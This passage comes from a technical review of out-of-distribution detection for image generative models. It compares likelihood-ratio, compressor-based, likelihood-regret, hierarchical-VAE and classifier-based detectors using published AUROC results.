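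| OOD source | Mutation | Gaussian blur | DCT | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.050 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| MNIST | 0.825 | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.731 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.783 | 0.230 | 0.348 | 0.655 |
| CelebA, original | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.373 | 0.324 |
| CelebA at 0.2 times the brightness | 0.010 | 0.941 | 0.822 | 0.575 |
| CelebA at 1.8 times the brightness | 0.870 | 0.004 | 0.371 | 0.524 |

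No column has good results in every row. Blurring greatly improves detection of SVHN but greatly worsens detection of MNIST, and mutation does the opposite. With the portraits, a change in brightness alone lowers the blurred base model's score from 0.941 to 0.004. The amount of damage also matters. Discarding 22 components instead of 28 raised the SVD score for MNIST from 0.731 to 0.984 but lowered the one for SVHN from 0.913 to 0.564.

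One would expect this if a base model is a guess about the OOD source. A model trained on blurred images gives high density to smooth ones, which lowers their ratio and gets them flagged. House numbers are smooth, and darkening a portrait shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels. Choi, Yoon and colleagues similarly conclude that images made by one perturbation cannot represent all OOD data. They ran this experiment only with VAEs, so it doesn't show how much a PixelCNN++ would depend on the perturbation.

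Their alternative, ROSE, needs no second model. It computes the score statistic separately for each layer, standardises the values and takes the largest. With the same VAEs, ROSE scored 0.995 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, where the ratio scored 0.844, and 0.907 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the ratio scored 0.050. With Glow, ROSE scored higher than the ratio on SVHN, at 0.940, but lower on MNIST, at 0.562 compared with 0.850.

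### A base model trained on general images

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained the base model on real images instead of damaged ones, using a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. They wanted it to capture the low-level patterns of photographs in general, such as smooth patches. They argue that these patterns account for most of any image's likelihood.

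Several experiments supported this. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the general collection ranked images almost identically by likelihood, with rank correlations above 0.96. Small Glows limited to 8×8 patches produced nearly the same ranking as full ones. Another test combined the strengths of the frequencies in one image with the positions (phases) of those in another. The result looked like the second image, but its likelihood followed that of the first. Finally, a Glow built from fully connected layers, which have no built-in bias towards neighbouring pixels, modelled FashionMNIST much worse than the ordinary Glow (4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9) but scored 0.81 on MNIST, where the ordinary one scored 0.15.

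The table shows their AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| OOD source | In-distribution model | Likelihood alone | General Glow as base | General PixelCNN++ as base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Glow | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| | PixelCNN++ | 0.126 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| LSUN | Glow | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| | PixelCNN++ | 0.748 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
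| CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| | PixelCNN++ | 0.517 | 0.575 | 0.635 |

With this base model, the ratio works for Glow as well as for PixelCNN++. It also does not worsen detection in the reverse direction, where SVHN against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.983 to 1.000 with Glow. The gain on the near-OOD pair is modest.

The two models usually need the same architecture. A general PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR-10 photographs much better than Glow does, but its advantage on SVHN is smaller. Subtracting its log-likelihood from Glow's therefore lowers the scores of the in-distribution CIFAR-10 photographs most, and the AUROC drops to 0.166. The opposite pairing, a PixelCNN++ with a general Glow as its base, raises the scores of those photographs relative to SVHN, which would explain its AUROC of 0.948.

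The detector relies on a small difference between two large numbers. On CIFAR-10 test images, the general Glow needs 3.41 bits per dimension and the in-distribution Glow 3.36, a difference of about 150 bits per image out of more than 10,000. Schirrmeister and colleagues started each in-distribution model from the weights of the general one and continued training on the smaller dataset. For CIFAR-100, this gave a better detector than training a model on CIFAR-100 alone for twice as long, probably because the two models then share more of the errors that the subtraction should remove.

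A single Glow can achieve much of the gain on SVHN. Glow produces its code in three stages, and the last stage, a 4×4 grid, carries most of the information about the object. Scoring images only by that stage's contribution to the log-likelihood gave 0.929 on SVHN, compared with 0.939 for the two-model ratio. The second model helped more on LSUN (0.892 against 0.828) and CIFAR-100 (0.668 against 0.600). However, the Glow used for the one-model score was initialized with the general model's weights.

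The general images can also serve as examples of what to reject. Schirrmeister and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the in-distribution model gives a general image a higher likelihood than the general model does. With Glow, the ratio then reached 0.986 on SVHN and 0.845 on CIFAR-100. The in-distribution model's likelihood alone scored 0.955 and 0.849, so the general model was hardly needed at test time. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is large, but CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection as the rejected examples, so the model had been trained to reject very similar images.

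A general base model also helped somewhat on images of a very different kind. In a test on brain scans, one type of MRI image was in-distribution and three other types were OOD. Glow's likelihood alone scored 0.533, and adding a base model trained on the general photographs raised this to 0.683. A base model trained on all four types of scan reached 0.783, but its training data included the OOD types.

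### A base model limited to local patterns

If neighbouring pixels account for most of the likelihood, a base model's architecture could restrict it to them. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, built such a model. Their autoregressive network predicts each pixel from only 24 others, the three to its left and a strip seven pixels wide in the three rows above. Its samples look locally plausible but depict nothing recognisable.

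They write the full PixelCNN as a product of a local and a non-local model,

p_full(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z,

where Z is a constant. The ratio p_full(x)/p_local(x) is then proportional to the density of the non-local model, which nobody has to train. Both factors describe the whole image, whereas Ren and colleagues divide the pixels into two groups. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh object that such a division may not suit every image and that random mutation has no principled justification. Their own model has a setting to choose as well, the size of the neighbourhood. If it grows too large, the local model becomes the full model and the ratio is 1 for every image.

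The average code lengths, in bits per dimension, show how the detector works:

| Training data | Test images | Full model | Local model | Local minus full, bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 | 86 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | −8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 399 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 61 |

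Using the whole image gives the full model a higher likelihood than the local model only on images like those it was trained on. On other images the two likelihoods are about equal, so their ratio stays near 1. The ratio's AUROC was 1.000 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, 0.969 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.949 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. The full PixelCNN's likelihood alone scored 0.074, 0.113 and 0.602 on the same pairs.

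These are the best results on the two main pairs for a two-model ratio that uses no auxiliary data. They do not cover near-OOD data, because Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left out CIFAR-100 on the mistaken grounds that it shares classes with CIFAR-10.

The second model is also very small. A version with the same backbone, built for lossless compression, takes up 2.75 megabytes, while a Glow with 44 million parameters takes up about 176 megabytes. Nearly all of the pair's cost lies in the full model, so the number of models is a poor measure of that cost.

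### Which base models can be shared

All three kinds of ratio need two trained models for a single dataset, but the totals diverge for a user with several.

| Base model | Training data of the base model | Shared between datasets? | Models for ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutated inputs | damaged in-distribution data | no | 20 |
| General images | large image collection | yes | 11 |
| Local patterns | in-distribution data | not as published | 20, ten of them small |

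The mutated-input model has to be retrained for each dataset because it learns that dataset's background. Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that their general model can be reused for any new dataset that forms part of the general distribution. The images must also have the same format, so their greyscale experiments used a greyscale version of the collection. When they trained the general model to reject in-distribution images as well, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.986 to 0.990, but the model could no longer be reused for other datasets.

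A shared local model looks feasible, although Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh did not test one as a detector. They trained a local model on ImageNet32 for compression, and it uses 3.51 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, 2.21 on SVHN and 3.43 on CelebA. Paired with the full CIFAR-10 model, it would leave an average gap of 0.39 bits on CIFAR-10, 0.08 on SVHN and 0.10 on CelebA, which is a wider separation than the original pair gives. Whether the AUROC would also rise depends on how much the gaps vary from image to image.

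Sharing a general model can also reduce the training that the in-distribution models need. Each of Schirrmeister and colleagues' experiments took two to eight days on one RTX 2080 graphics card. The general Glow needed as many training steps as a model of a single dataset, but Glows that started from its weights needed less than a fifth of the usual training to surpass the detection results of Glows trained from scratch. At that rate, ten datasets would require about three full training runs, one for the general model and two for the ten shortened runs combined. Ten one-model detectors trained from scratch would require ten full runs, though they too could start from a general model.

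## One model compared with a compressor or with itself

Someone still has to train a shared base model once. DoSE avoids this extra training by giving up the ratio and testing several statistics from one model. Other detectors keep the ratio without a second training run. They compare the trained model with an image compressor, with itself refitted to the test image, or with itself given only the image's coarse content.

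### Likelihood and compressed size

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) starts by ranking many unrelated datasets by the likelihood that one model gives them. The model, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, gave the highest likelihoods to squares of a single colour. Handwritten characters, MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothes, which all have large empty backgrounds, came next. Random noise got the lowest likelihoods, below colourful photographs of traffic signs.

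To vary only complexity, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images in blocks and enlarged the result to the original size. A block of one pixel leaves the noise unchanged, and a 32×32 block turns it into a square of a single color. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

In theory, an image's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute this length, but the size of a losslessly compressed file gives an upper bound. Across 12 datasets, Serrà and colleagues found that compressed size and log-likelihood had correlations of −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Pooling such different datasets probably strengthens the correlation, since plain squares and pure noise lie at opposite extremes of both measures. But Bomatter and colleagues found a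 strong relation within the CIFAR-10 test images alone.

The bias affects brain recordings as well as images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods, and high-amplitude artefacts had particularly low ones. Recordings resampled at 125 to 200 Hz also had higher likelihoods than the in-distribution recordings at 100 Hz, possibly because a higher sampling rate makes neighbouring values more alike.

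### A compressor as the base model

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high value marks the image as OOD.

This is a likelihood ratio, because a lossless compressor is also a probability model. Suppose a compressor can produce only three files, 0, 10 and 11. None is the beginning of another, so a decoder can always detect where a file ends. The files are 1, 2 and 2 bits long, and the values of 2^(−length) are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1. For any code of this type the sum is at most 1, so an image that compresses to n bits can be given the probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is higher for shorter files. S is then the logarithm of the ratio of the compressor's probability to the generative model's, divided by the number of colour values.

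An example with invented figures, in bits per dimension, compares a complex in-distribution image with a simple OOD one:

| Image | Generative model | Compressor | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in long grass | 3.6 | 5.4 | −1.8 |
| House number on a plain wall | 2.3 | 3.2 | −0.9 |

The house number's likelihood is higher than the dog's by 1.3 bits per dimension, or about 4,000 bits for the whole image, and its compressed file is smaller. But the generative model trained on CIFAR-10 saves 1.8 bits per dimension over the compressor on the dog and only 0.9 on the house number, so S ranks the house number as more suspicious.

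Serrà and colleagues suggest several ways to set the threshold, including flagging every image with S above zero, which means the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the generative model does. That rule would flag neither image in this example, so a threshold based on in-distribution scores is safer.

### The choice of compressor

Serrà and colleagues tested PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, the most recent of the three formats. The table gives their AUROCs.

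| Pair | Model | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| | PixelCNN++ | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| | PixelCNN++ | 0.583 | 0.514 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | Glow | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| | PixelCNN++ | 0.756 | 0.640 | 0.776 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | Glow | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
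| | PixelCNN++ | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.967 |

The choice of compressor strongly affects the results, although Serrà and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free. With FLIF, the score detects both SVHN and MNIST well. JPEG2000 gives the best results on SVHN, but with Glow it does no better than guessing on MNIST. A developer without OOD data could not tell which format to use.

The Glow figures are also somewhat too high, because the in-distribution scores come from training images. When Serrà and colleagues used unseen CIFAR-10 test images as the OOD source, Glow with FLIF scored 0.618, where a detector should score 0.5. Part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 therefore reflects the difference between training images and new ones. PixelCNN++ scored 0.514 on the same check, and it barely detects CIFAR-100.

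Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the test with PNG and held-out images. On SVHN they measured 0.754 with Glow and 0.823 with PixelCNN++, near the original PNG result of 0.787, so the gap between these figures and 0.950 comes mainly from the compressor. On CIFAR-100, Glow scored 0.573 instead of the original 0.683, an expected drop after removing the training images from the test.

Serrà and colleagues also report that larger Glow models detect out-of-distribution images better. The AUROC on SVHN rises from 0.765 for the smallest model to 0.783 and then to 0.950 for the full-size model. They describe these as PNG results, but 0.950 matches their FLIF result for the full-size model. That model scored 0.787 with PNG, so most of the apparent gain from size may come from switching compressors.

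The compressor is a poor detector on its own, and the useful information is in the difference between its code length and Glow's. Treating large files as out-of-distribution gives 0.077 on SVHN and 0.483 on CIFAR-100, close to the 0.083 and 0.582 from Glow's likelihood. Treating small files as out-of-distribution would raise the SVHN score to 0.923 without any generative model, but it would score 0 on random noise.

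### Where the compressor score fails

The correction assumes that the generative model beats the compressor by more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) found that this assumption can fail badly with VAEs. With PNG as the compressor, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.912 on SVHN but only 0.032 on random noise, which the VAE's likelihood alone detected perfectly. Under the VAE, noise is on average only 1.86 nats per dimension less likely than CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.33 nats under Glow. Noise is also almost impossible to compress, so subtracting its large file size outweighs the small difference in likelihood.

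The failure also occurs with natural images. Bomatter and colleagues used PNG as the compressor and a flow-matching model trained on CelebA. They measured 0.224 on CIFAR-10 and 0.077 on SVHN, compared with 0.728 and 0.179 for the likelihood alone. The model usually saved more bits over PNG on a house number than on a portrait. Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that such failures occur because PNG and the generative model treat low-level patterns differently, so subtraction doesn't cancel them.

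This detector needs very little extra computation. Serrà and colleagues trained each model in "some hours" on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, and compressing a small image is fast. The compressor removes the need to train a base model, but someone has to have designed it, and the user has to find one that suits the data. Lossless compressors are easy to find for images, audio and text, but Bomatter and colleagues object that less common kinds of data may have no suitable compressor.

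Compressed size is still used to correct for image complexity. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) applies this correction to tests for memorised training images, since simple images can otherwise look memorised. The correction divides the test statistic by a power of the file size instead of subtracting. With JPEG, a power of 1 worked across the datasets, so the method needed no tuning. Ordinary JPEG is lossy, and it serves here only as a measure of complexity, not as a probability model.

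### Refitting the encoder to each image

Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret for VAEs, for which comparison with a compressor was unreliable. A VAE's encoder may infer poor codes for an unfamiliar image, so adjusting the encoder to that one image should raise the likelihood bound considerably. The same adjustment should raise the bound only slightly for a familiar image.

The method works as follows:

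1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the test image with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder to raise the bound for this image alone.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
4. Use the increase, called the regret, as the OOD score, and restore the original encoder before the next image.

Writing B for the bound and q for the encoder's distribution over codes, the regret is

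R(x) = B(x; q_refitted) − B(x; q_trained).

The bound equals log p(x) minus the divergence between q and the true distribution of codes, p(z|x). Since the decoder does not change, log p(x) does not change either, and it cancels:

R(x) = KL(q_trained ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q_refitted ‖ p(z|x)).

Regret therefore measures how much the encoder's guess can improve. It does not depend directly on how probable the image is, which helps explain why simple images no longer get an automatic advantage.

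In practice, Xiao and colleagues estimate both likelihoods by averaging over several sampled codes, which tightens the bound. With unlimited samples, both estimates would converge to the same log p(x) and the regret would be zero. The method therefore works only because the estimates are imperfect, and drawing many more samples to improve them could weaken the detector.

Of the two versions tested, one adjusts all of the encoder's weights in 100 steps, and the other directly adjusts the mean and variance of the code in 300 steps.

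| Pair | VAE likelihood | Regret, whole encoder | Regret, mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.640 |

Regret turns a very poor detector into a good one on the two main pairs, although the PNG score did slightly better on SVHN with the same kind of VAE. Regret is much weaker on portraits and scenes. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these images are hard to detect without class labels because their textures resemble those of CIFAR-10. On random noise, where the PNG score failed, regret reached 0.994.

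The detector works only if the refitting is restricted. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the decoder instead of the encoder, the AUROC fell to 0.189 on MNIST and 0.212 on SVHN. An adjusted decoder can fit almost any single image, familiar or not, whereas adjusting the encoder changes only the code, and the fixed decoder limits what a code can produce. Because regret depends on a narrow code, it is hard to transfer to Glow or PixelCNN++, which have no comparable part to adjust.

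Larger VAEs can also make regret less accurate. When Xiao and colleagues varied the number of channels in each layer of the CIFAR-10 model, regret scored 0.868 on SVHN at a quarter of the standard width, 0.814 at twice the width and 0.790 at four times. They found that the large models overfitted, giving new CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than the standard model did. The encoder's estimates for these images then leave more room for improvement, so they also have high regret. For FashionMNIST, width made little difference.

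Regret avoids training a second model but adds an optimisation run for every test image. In the experiments, this took less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as one likelihood estimate. At 0.3 seconds each, refitting for 288,000 images takes a day of computing, so a system that screens many inputs could soon use more computing on refitting than on training a base model. Larger models also make each step slower. The version that adjusts the whole encoder needs a separate copy of the encoder's weights for each image, which makes it hard to process images in batches.

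### Replacing the details with typical ones

A VAE with several layers of codes allows a comparison without refitting. The lowest code, z₁, is closest to the image and holds mostly fine detail, while the highest, z_L, holds the image's general content. To generate an image, the model draws z_L from a fixed prior, then each lower code given the one above it, and finally the image given z₁.

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, argue that low-level features carry over between datasets. They trained one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, then compared the two encoders' features for the same images. The features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in the later ones. The FashionMNIST model also reconstructed MNIST digits well from the full set of codes. When it was given only the higher codes and generated the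 lower ones itself, the reconstructions looked more like clothes.

Similarly, as a model trained on CelebA portraits relied on fewer of an image's codes, it first replaced a person's sunglasses with ordinary glasses, then removed the glasses. The model fills in whatever is common in its training data.

The ordinary likelihood bound hides this difference because its terms are sums over the values in each code, and the lowest code has by far the most values. In the model for greyscale images, z₁ has 1,568 values, z₂ has 16 and z₃ has 8, so the higher codes contribute very little to the bound.

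Havtorn and colleagues therefore compare the ordinary bound with a looser one that takes only the codes above layer k from the encoder. The model's own prior supplies the lower ones. To derive it, write the likelihood as an integral over all codes and split the prior at layer k:

log p(x) = log ∫ p(x|z) p(z≤k|z>k) p(z>k) dz.

Multiplying and dividing by the encoder's distribution q(z>k|x) turns the integral into an average over upper codes drawn from the encoder and lower codes drawn from the prior given those upper codes:

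log p(x) = log E[ p(x|z) p(z>k) / q(z>k|x) ].

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x|z) + log p(z>k) − log q(z>k|x) ] = B>k(x).

The prior of the lower codes does not appear inside the brackets because the average already draws from it. With k = 0, every code comes from the encoder and the formula gives the ordinary bound B(x). The OOD score is the difference between the two bounds:

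LLR>k(x) = B(x) − B>k(x).

Each bound equals log p(x) minus a divergence from the true distribution of codes. As with regret, log p(x) cancels:

LLR>k(x) = KL(p(z≤k|z>k) q(z>k|x) ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

The score is high when typical details are a poor substitute for the image's real ones. Drawing many codes tightens the ordinary bound, which removes the second divergence but leaves the first. More samples should therefore improve this detector, whereas they would eventually reduce likelihood regret to zero.

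The average code lengths from the FashionMNIST model show how the score works. They are lower than Glow's because the model was built for images with only black and white pixels.

| Test images | Ordinary bound, bits per dimension | Bound with k = 1 | Difference, bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 44 |
| MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 223 |

The ordinary bound gives MNIST digits a higher likelihood than images of clothes. But replacing an image's fine detail with detail typical of clothes lowers the bound, in bits, about five times as much for digits as for clothes. The score's AUROC on this pair was 0.964 with one sample and 0.984 with 250, compared with 0.268 for the ordinary bound.

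On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the score reached 0.811. A larger model, BIVA, which has ten layers of codes and an encoder that runs in both directions, raised this to 0.891. When Havtorn and colleagues applied the compressor score to their smaller model, it reached 0.833, so with that model the hierarchy did not beat a compressor on this pair.

### Choosing the layer and the size of the codes

The result on SVHN also depends on k. With k = 1, replacing the lowest code increases the smaller CIFAR-10 model's bits per dimension by an average of 14.1 on CIFAR-10 images but only 7.6 on SVHN, when the increase should be larger on SVHN. With k = 2, it is larger on SVHN, at 61.4 compared with 50.6 on CIFAR-10. Havtorn and colleagues reported the k with the highest AUROC for each OOD dataset. Choosing k this way uses OOD data, although they call the method fully unsupervised.

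For practical use, they propose computing the score at every k and choosing the layer where the input differs most from in-distribution images. This rule requires no OOD data, but the reported AUROCs did not use it. Taking the most extreme of several scores would also raise more false alarms unless the threshold were adjusted to account for this.

In *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) studied how to size the codes in each layer. They kept the total number of code values fixed and varied r, the ratio of each layer's size to that of the layer below it. For a total of 224 values in three layers, r = 0.5 gives layers of 128, 64 and 32 values, while r = 0.1 gives 202, 20 and 2. A top layer of 2 values is too small to hold much information, and CIFAR-10 images reconstructed from it were hardly informative. Very large layers add little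 benefit, and upper codes can stop depending on the image, a failure called posterior collapse.

Williamson and colleagues found that tuning the ratio r improved detection and that the best ratio for a training dataset carried over to different OOD sources. They also proved that a best ratio exists, under assumptions about how layer size affects detection, but the proof does not give its value. A developer has to find it by training a separate generative model for each ratio tried, even though the finished detector uses only one.

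Even without such a search, one hierarchical model can take a long time to train. On a GTX 1080 Ti, Havtorn and colleagues needed about two days for the smaller model and a week for BIVA. Serrà and colleagues trained a Glow or PixelCNN++ in some hours on the same type of card. Two ordinary models could therefore take less time to train than one hierarchical model. At test time, the method needs one pass per layer to compare all values of k, and drawing 250 samples multiplies that work. Unlike regret, the method can process images in batches.

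Havtorn and colleagues expect the score to fail when OOD inputs differ from the training data only in low-level statistics, because it detects differences in content. One of their tests is consistent with this. When they tested the FashionMNIST model against photographs of toys with inverted brightness, the ordinary bound reached 0.965 and the ratio 0.941. They did not test the score on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

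### Losses where the likelihood already works

All of these corrections can worsen detection on dataset pairs where the plain likelihood already works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Resultant* that a new score should at least match the plain likelihood on every pair, including these. The table shows results for one such pair, SVHN against CIFAR-10.

| Score | Source | Model | Likelihood alone | Corrected score |
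|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | Schirrmeister and colleagues | Glow | 0.983 | 0.744 |
| PNG | Schirrmeister and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.979 | 0.768 |
| PNG | Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| PNG | Xiao and colleagues | VAE | 0.982 | 0.524 |
| Likelihood regret | Xiao and colleagues | VAE | 0.982 | 0.924 |
| Hierarchical ratio, k = 1 | Havtorn and colleagues | Hierarchical VAE | 0.992 | 0.939 |

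The compressor score loses the most accuracy. Serrà and colleagues did not test this direction, but Xiao and colleagues later tested it with Glow and got only 0.518.

Li, Wang and colleagues measure a score's advantage over the log-likelihood by how much it widens the average gap between in-distribution and OOD inputs. For the compressor score, this advantage is the average compressed size of the in-distribution images minus that of the OOD images. Correcting for compressed size therefore helps when the OOD images are simpler, such as house numbers given to a model trained on CIFAR-10, and hurts when they are more complex. The hierarchical ratio is not guaranteed an advantage either. The measure is only a rough guide to accuracy, because doubling a score doubles its average gap but leaves its AUROC unchanged.

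Resultant, the detector proposed by Li, Wang and colleagues, corrects a VAE's likelihood in two ways. After training, it replaces the standard Gaussian prior with a distribution fitted to the codes of the training images, because the codes of OOD images can fall well within the Gaussian. It also adds a correction based on a compressor. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the combination matches or beats the uncorrected likelihood on a wide range of dataset pairs. Resultant would usually be counted as using one generative model, but the fitted prior is a second, smaller one that learns the distribution of codes instead of images.

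## A classifier in place of generative models

A likelihood-ratio detector trains two density models only to compute the ratio of their densities. Zhang and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and may be unnecessary. They train no generative model and instead estimate the ratio directly with a binary classifier, an ordinary network that learns to tell in-distribution images from base images.

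### From a classifier's output to a ratio

Give in-distribution images the label y = 1 and base images the label y = 0, and let each make up half of the training examples. By Bayes' rule,

p(y=1|x) = ½ p_in(x) / p(x) and p(y=0|x) = ½ p_base(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of the two kinds of image mixed together. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels p(x) and the halves:

p_in(x) / p_base(x) = p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) = c / (1 − c),

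where c is the probability that the image is in-distribution. If the classifier outputs 0.9, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the image is nine times as dense under the in-distribution data as under the base data. An output of 0.5 means a ratio of 1.

Training with the standard loss, cross-entropy, moves the classifier's output c towards this probability. The loss is −log c for an in-distribution image and −log(1 − c) for a base image. If 90% of the examples at some x were in-distribution, the average loss there would be −0.9 log c − 0.1 log(1 − c), which is lowest at c = 0.9.

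The even split affects only the scale of c/(1 − c). With six base images for every in-distribution one, c/(1 − c) would be a sixth of the density ratio for every image, so the AUROC would stay the same. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an ideal binary classifier ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does, whatever the proportions.

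Their proof also covers Bishop's rule. Uniform random noise has the same density everywhere, so an ideal classifier that separates training images from noise ranks inputs by p_in(x) alone. Real networks are far from this ideal. Such a classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, detected noise perfectly but scored 0.712 on SVHN and 0.347 on LSUN scenes. The likelihood of a PixelCNN++, which should give the same ranking, scored 0.071 and 0.890 on the same two datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who ran the comparison, attribute the differences to chance, because neither kind of training constrains the scores of other natural images.

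Mutated images, which Ren and colleagues used as base data, did not work much better. A classifier trained against them scored 0.551 on SVHN. Bitterwolf and colleagues used Ren and colleagues' code to train the corresponding pair of PixelCNN++ models, which scored 0.126, compared with the published figure of about 0.93.

### Crops and general images

Zhang and colleagues tried two other sources of base images. The first imitates a base model limited to local patterns. They cut a random square out of a training image, between 16 and 30 pixels wide for colour images, and enlarge it to the original 32×32. The crop should keep the local texture of the training data. The imitation is rough because a 30-pixel crop of a truck still shows a truck, and enlarging a small crop blurs its texture.

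The second source is a set of 300,000 general images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe that collection in *80 million tiny images* as 79,302,017 colour images from the internet, each 32×32 pixels and loosely labelled with one of 75,062 English nouns. For FashionMNIST, Zhang and colleagues converted the 300,000 images to greyscale.

They also add the training images to both base datasets, because their theory requires the base distribution to cover the in-distribution one. If base images are drawn uniformly from a pool of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 300,000 general ones, a seventh of the base density is in-distribution density, so the ratio cannot exceed 7 and an ideal classifier's output cannot exceed 0.875. This limit does not change the ranking, since the ratio still rises with the one computed without the added images.

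### Why both classes get the same noise

The ratio is undefined for any image whose base density is zero. Adding Gaussian noise to the base images solves this in theory, because it spreads some density over every possible image. But if only the base images were noisy, the classifier could separate the classes by detecting the noise and would learn nothing else. This happened in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), where the classifier memorised the noise in distorted training images and became no better at detecting new OOD inputs.

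Zhang and colleagues therefore add the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to both classes during training. They measured the AUROC after every pass through the data and found that the noise made it higher and much steadier. Steadiness is useful because a developer without OOD data cannot tell when to stop training.

The noise makes the ratio defined everywhere, but the classifier's estimate of it can still be unreliable, because the classifier has to extrapolate when neither class contains anything like the test image. In 3,072 dimensions, a slightly noisy photograph of a dog is still far from a photograph of a house number.

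### Results

The AUROCs below are averages over five runs.

| Pair | Crops as base | General images as base |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.731 | 0.973 |
| FashionMNIST against NotMNIST | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.583 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.982 | 0.879 |
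| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.477 | 0.644 |
| CIFAR-100 against LSUN | 0.950 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.385 | 0.905 |

With general images, the classifier does well on both main pairs and reaches 0.859 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where most detectors based on generative models score between 0.5 and 0.7. With crops, it matches its performance with general images only on SVHN (a second table in the paper gives 0.972 instead of 0.980). Crops may work there because house numbers, like enlarged crops, are smooth.

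Smoothness cannot explain the results on LSUN, where the same cropping procedure gives 0.370 with CIFAR-10 as training data and 0.950 with CIFAR-100. A developer could not have predicted either figure, so crops are a poor choice when the OOD source is unknown.

General images are the worse of the two bases when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset and SVHN or LSUN is the OOD dataset. The density ratios of CIFAR-100 test images were widely spread and overlapped heavily with those of OOD images. This is probably because CIFAR-100's hundred classes cover much of what a general image collection contains, which leaves the classifier less to learn from.

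Zhang and colleagues compare their detector with the likelihood ratios of Schirrmeister and colleagues, which use general images from the same collection. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the classifier scores clearly higher on CIFAR-100, at 0.859 against 0.668 for two Glows. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, two PixelCNN++ models do slightly better than the classifier on SVHN (0.900) and LSUN (0.876) but worse on CIFAR-10 (0.545).

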